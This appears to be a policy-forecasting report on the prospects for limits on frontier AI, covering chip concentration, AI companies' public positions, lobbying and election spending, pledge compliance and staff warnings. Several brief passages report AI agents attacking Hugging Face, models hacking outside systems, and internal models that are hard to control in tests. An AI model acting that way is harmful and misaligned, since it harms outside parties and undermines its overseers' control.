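| Size of the largest data centre | About 700,000 H100-equivalents | Rising fast |
| Share of the five largest chip owners | 71% at the end of 2025 | Rising |
| Main designers of AI chips | 5 | Steady |

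The number of chip designers is the best of these counts for judging whether states could enforce a limit. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. A new AI developer would need to get chips from one of these companies or from a small rival, and chip sales leave traces in company accounts. Neither secret training runs nor better algorithms affect the count.

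It is a poor guide to when states will agree, because it hardly changes. The balance between chip designers does change, but its effect on the chance of an agreement is unclear. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. That would leave fewer factories to inspect, but it could also convince Washington that it doesn't need a deal, as happened in the exercise where China had nothing to offer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead.

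Training runs are the worst basis for a forecasting question because a single disclosure can change the count for earlier dates. Suppose a question asked whether Epoch AI would list at least eight models above 10²⁶, and on 3 December 2026 the list had ten, four of them Claude models. The answer that day would be yes. If Epoch AI then lowered its estimates for those four below 10²⁶ because of Kaplan's statement, six would remain, and a week later the answer would be no. Counting only models whose whole error range lies above 10²⁶ would be more stable, but a speculative estimate would then have to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁷, six times the largest known run.

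The source can also change its definitions. Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels and widened the scope of its documentation in 2025, according to its *Changelog*. A forecasting question should therefore specify a named source's estimate in the version available on a fixed date, and the organisers should save a copy of that version. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) is one such copy, with its data frozen at May 2026.

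A question about chip ownership could read:

> Will Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies owned at least 8% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027? The question resolves on the median estimate in the last version of its AI Chip Owners dataset published by 30 June 2028. Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad do not count. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the dataset, or has begun to include smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad, three judges named before forecasting opens will apply the same rules to the best public evidence.

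The six-month wait gives Epoch AI time to process company accounts for the last quarter of 2027. Organisers should also publish the 90% interval with the answer, so that readers don't mistake a median of 7.9% for clear evidence that China's share stayed below 8%.

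## What AI companies say and pay for

A limit on frontier AI would first bind a handful of companies, whose positions may change sooner than their governments' do. Governments rely on AI companies for technical advice, jobs and, in the United States, campaign money. When a company accepts a rule, it also weakens the argument that the rule would ruin its industry. DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol.

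Some sceptics think companies endorse global rules because such rules are a long way off. According to gentic.news, AI companies can support a slowdown in principle if they make it conditional on global coordination, knowing that this condition is unlikely to be met. Others suspect that companies want to burden their rivals. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls slowing the frontier a moat, and *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulation because it writes the regulation itself.

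Events in 2026 give little support to the theory that companies lead and governments follow. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it. The statement asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, and Trump still rejected global regulation in November. DuPont's shift on CFCs mattered because American negotiators already wanted limits and industry opposition was the obstacle. In 2026 the president seems to be a bigger obstacle than the companies, so another corporate endorsement should barely change a forecast.

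### Positions and changes of position

OpenAI has changed its position most. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In July 2026 he said he had discussed with the White House the need to slow AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That September, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), called for compulsory safety standards, voluntary slowdowns until those exist, and international coordination as a top priority for governments. The essay also says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

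In June 2026 Anthropic ruled out pausing alone and said that a credible slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another (Quartz, 2026). In September its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers.

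| Developer | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Asked for licensing in 2023; opposed approval before release in 2025 | Endorsed the July statement; its chief scientist proposed common limits in November |
| Anthropic | Endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025 | Endorsed the July statement; wants a slower pace but not a pause |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 | Head of AI safety signed the July statement; chief executive backed Amodei's September essay |
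| Meta | Refused to sign the EU code | Chief scientist signed the July statement |
| xAI | Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause; xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Musk backed Amodei's September essay |
| Chinese developers | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments in 2024 | No leading developer seems to have endorsed a coordinated slowdown |

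Fortune names the senior signatories of the July statement, and Trent reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay. Public endorsements like these don't reliably predict conduct. Musk, for example, announced xAI less than four months after signing the 2023 letter. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* lists France's Mistral among the signatories' employers but no Chinese company, so the statement is no evidence that Chinese developers would accept a limit.

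The AI Daily Brief notes a common criticism of the July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. The companies answer that a lab that slows down alone falls behind. Both sides would therefore expect a company to call for coordination and keep racing. A forecaster can try to tell a sincere company from a stalling one by looking at whether it works to create the conditions it says are missing, such as methods of verification or legal permission for rivals to cooperate.

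Pachocki's proposal for common limits, reported in November in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), is a modest example. Developers would promise not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they had reached a stated goal in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so measuring loss per piece would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. Measuring it per character should remove most of that bias. Until the companies agree on such details, OpenAI has given up nothing by making the proposal.

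### Lobbying in Washington

| Spender | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | First half |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | First half |
| Google | About $6.5 million | First half |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | First half |
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third quarter |

The first four figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times, and Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts the two labs' combined spending for the second quarter at a record $3.17 million. That implies they spent about $2.58 million in the first quarter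 and 23% more in the second. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

These sums are small for the companies. Todd counted combined revenue of $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic in July, and at that rate they would take in their half-year lobbying budget in about 30 minutes. A rise in spending also doesn't show what a company wants, because American lobbying reports name the bills and agencies that lobbyists dealt with, but not which side the company took or how much it spent on each bill. The reports also leave out lobbying of state and foreign governments, most advertising, and grants to think tanks.

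### Money in the 2026 midterms

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to track two rival networks of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded one network, Leading the Future, which aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. The other network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

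The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost in June. The networks then became more cautious and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

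*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First, which opposed the industry's campaign against regulation, called the result a crushing blow to that campaign. However, a bad year for Republicans in general would have produced the same result.

Disclosure is worse for election spending than for lobbying. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules. Nonprofits usually don't have to name their donors, and federal records don't cover committees that work only on state elections, such as those Meta set up in 2025.

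A bigger problem for forecasting treaties is that this money was spent to influence domestic rules. OpenAI endorsed the July statement in the same year that its president helped fund a campaign against state regulation. Those positions are compatible if OpenAI's leaders want one rule for everyone instead of fifty state rules, but the stalling theory also predicts this combination.

### Which bills companies support

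Companies' positions on bills are a better test than their positions on general principles, because a bill specifies whom it would bind. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Elon Musk had supported it. Anthropic had concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

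*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later passage in which Amodei says that states should mostly stay free to pass stricter laws and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Both conditions would burden Anthropic, which counts against the view that it wants weak national rules.

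However, the three bills Amodei asked Congress to pass (the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills) are meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips. They would mainly bind chip makers and exporters, and would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei sees no conflict between export controls and coordination with China on safety, but the Chinese government may see one.

### How companies have kept the Seoul pledges

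By the ITU's count, six of the 16 companies that made the Seoul pledges fully met the deadline for publishing plans for severe risks. The companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

Companies score lower on later scorecards because these grade what the plans contain. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' plans between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A plan that combined the best practices already in use would have scored only 52%. Few companies had specified which capabilities would make them pause development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken the most important Seoul promise.

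The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, uses a panel of outside experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D. The institute campaigns for strict rules, so the ranking is probably more useful than the grades. Neither scorecard can show what a company does internally when a model approaches a threshold, but evaluators embedded in the company might be able to, if it let them publish what they find.

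### Warnings from staff

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. That is a large number of sources for a news story, but without a survey, the share of staff who hold these views is unknown.

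Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run. The report can't have prompted that decision, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned delays to pre-training in reply to Mills. OpenAI had also already adopted new safety requirements. Doubts inside the companies may well have come first, but outsiders learned of them too late to use them.

The earlier cases are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement soon after their staff signed it, but Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the text. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger of AI, days before Amodei's first essay. Amodei gave other reasons for writing it: faster progress since the summer and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

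One case points clearly the other way. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a New York Times finding that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI paused some work only in August, once the danger was plain. Incidents seem to have changed company policy more than staff warnings did, although the press would rarely learn of warnings that executives heeded early.

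### Ranking the signals by cost

| Signal | Example from 2026 | Cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying or withholding a model | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks; OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead |
| Giving outsiders employee-like access | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Damaging findings may become public |
| Supporting a bill that binds the company | None among the three bills Amodei named | High if the bill may pass, otherwise close to zero |
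| Lobbying and donations | $5.75 million from two labs in six months | Small compared with revenue |
| Signing a non-binding text | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Embarrassment if the company ignores it |
| Calling for international coordination | The July statement | Almost nothing |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei said it was only a start.

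Delays cost the most, but a company may delay a model because it is unsafe to sell, whatever other countries do. It can also end a delay whenever it likes, whereas a law would bind its successors and its competitors. Support for a binding bill is therefore the most useful signal to track, provided the bill has some chance of passing. A forecaster could ask at the end of each quarter:

> How many of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have publicly supported a named bill in the US Congress that would bind them? The bill must have passed at least one committee, carry penalties, and either require outside testing of frontier models before release or limit how they are trained. Support must appear in testimony, a signed letter or a post on the company's own website. Bills on chip exports do not count, and neither does support that depends on overriding stricter state laws.

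The three bills in Amodei's November essay would not add to this count. Lobbying reports come out 20 days after each quarter ends and can confirm that a company lobbied on the bill, but not which side it took. A rise in the count from zero to three would be good evidence that Congress might act, but weaker evidence of a treaty, since Beijing would still have to agree.

The other quarterly check is whether at least two of the five companies have signed a common limit on development, with a stated threshold and an outside body to confirm compliance. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the labs in a September letter to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). No such framework seems to exist yet. Competition law may be one reason, because rivals who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution. Amodei accepts that some kinds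 of coordination would need government support. Companies would probably make a public request to the Justice Department for clearance before adopting any common limit. Gold reports that AI labs were already raising antitrust with Washington in the third quarter, but it's unclear from the subject alone whether they want permission to slow down together or help with an ordinary business dispute.
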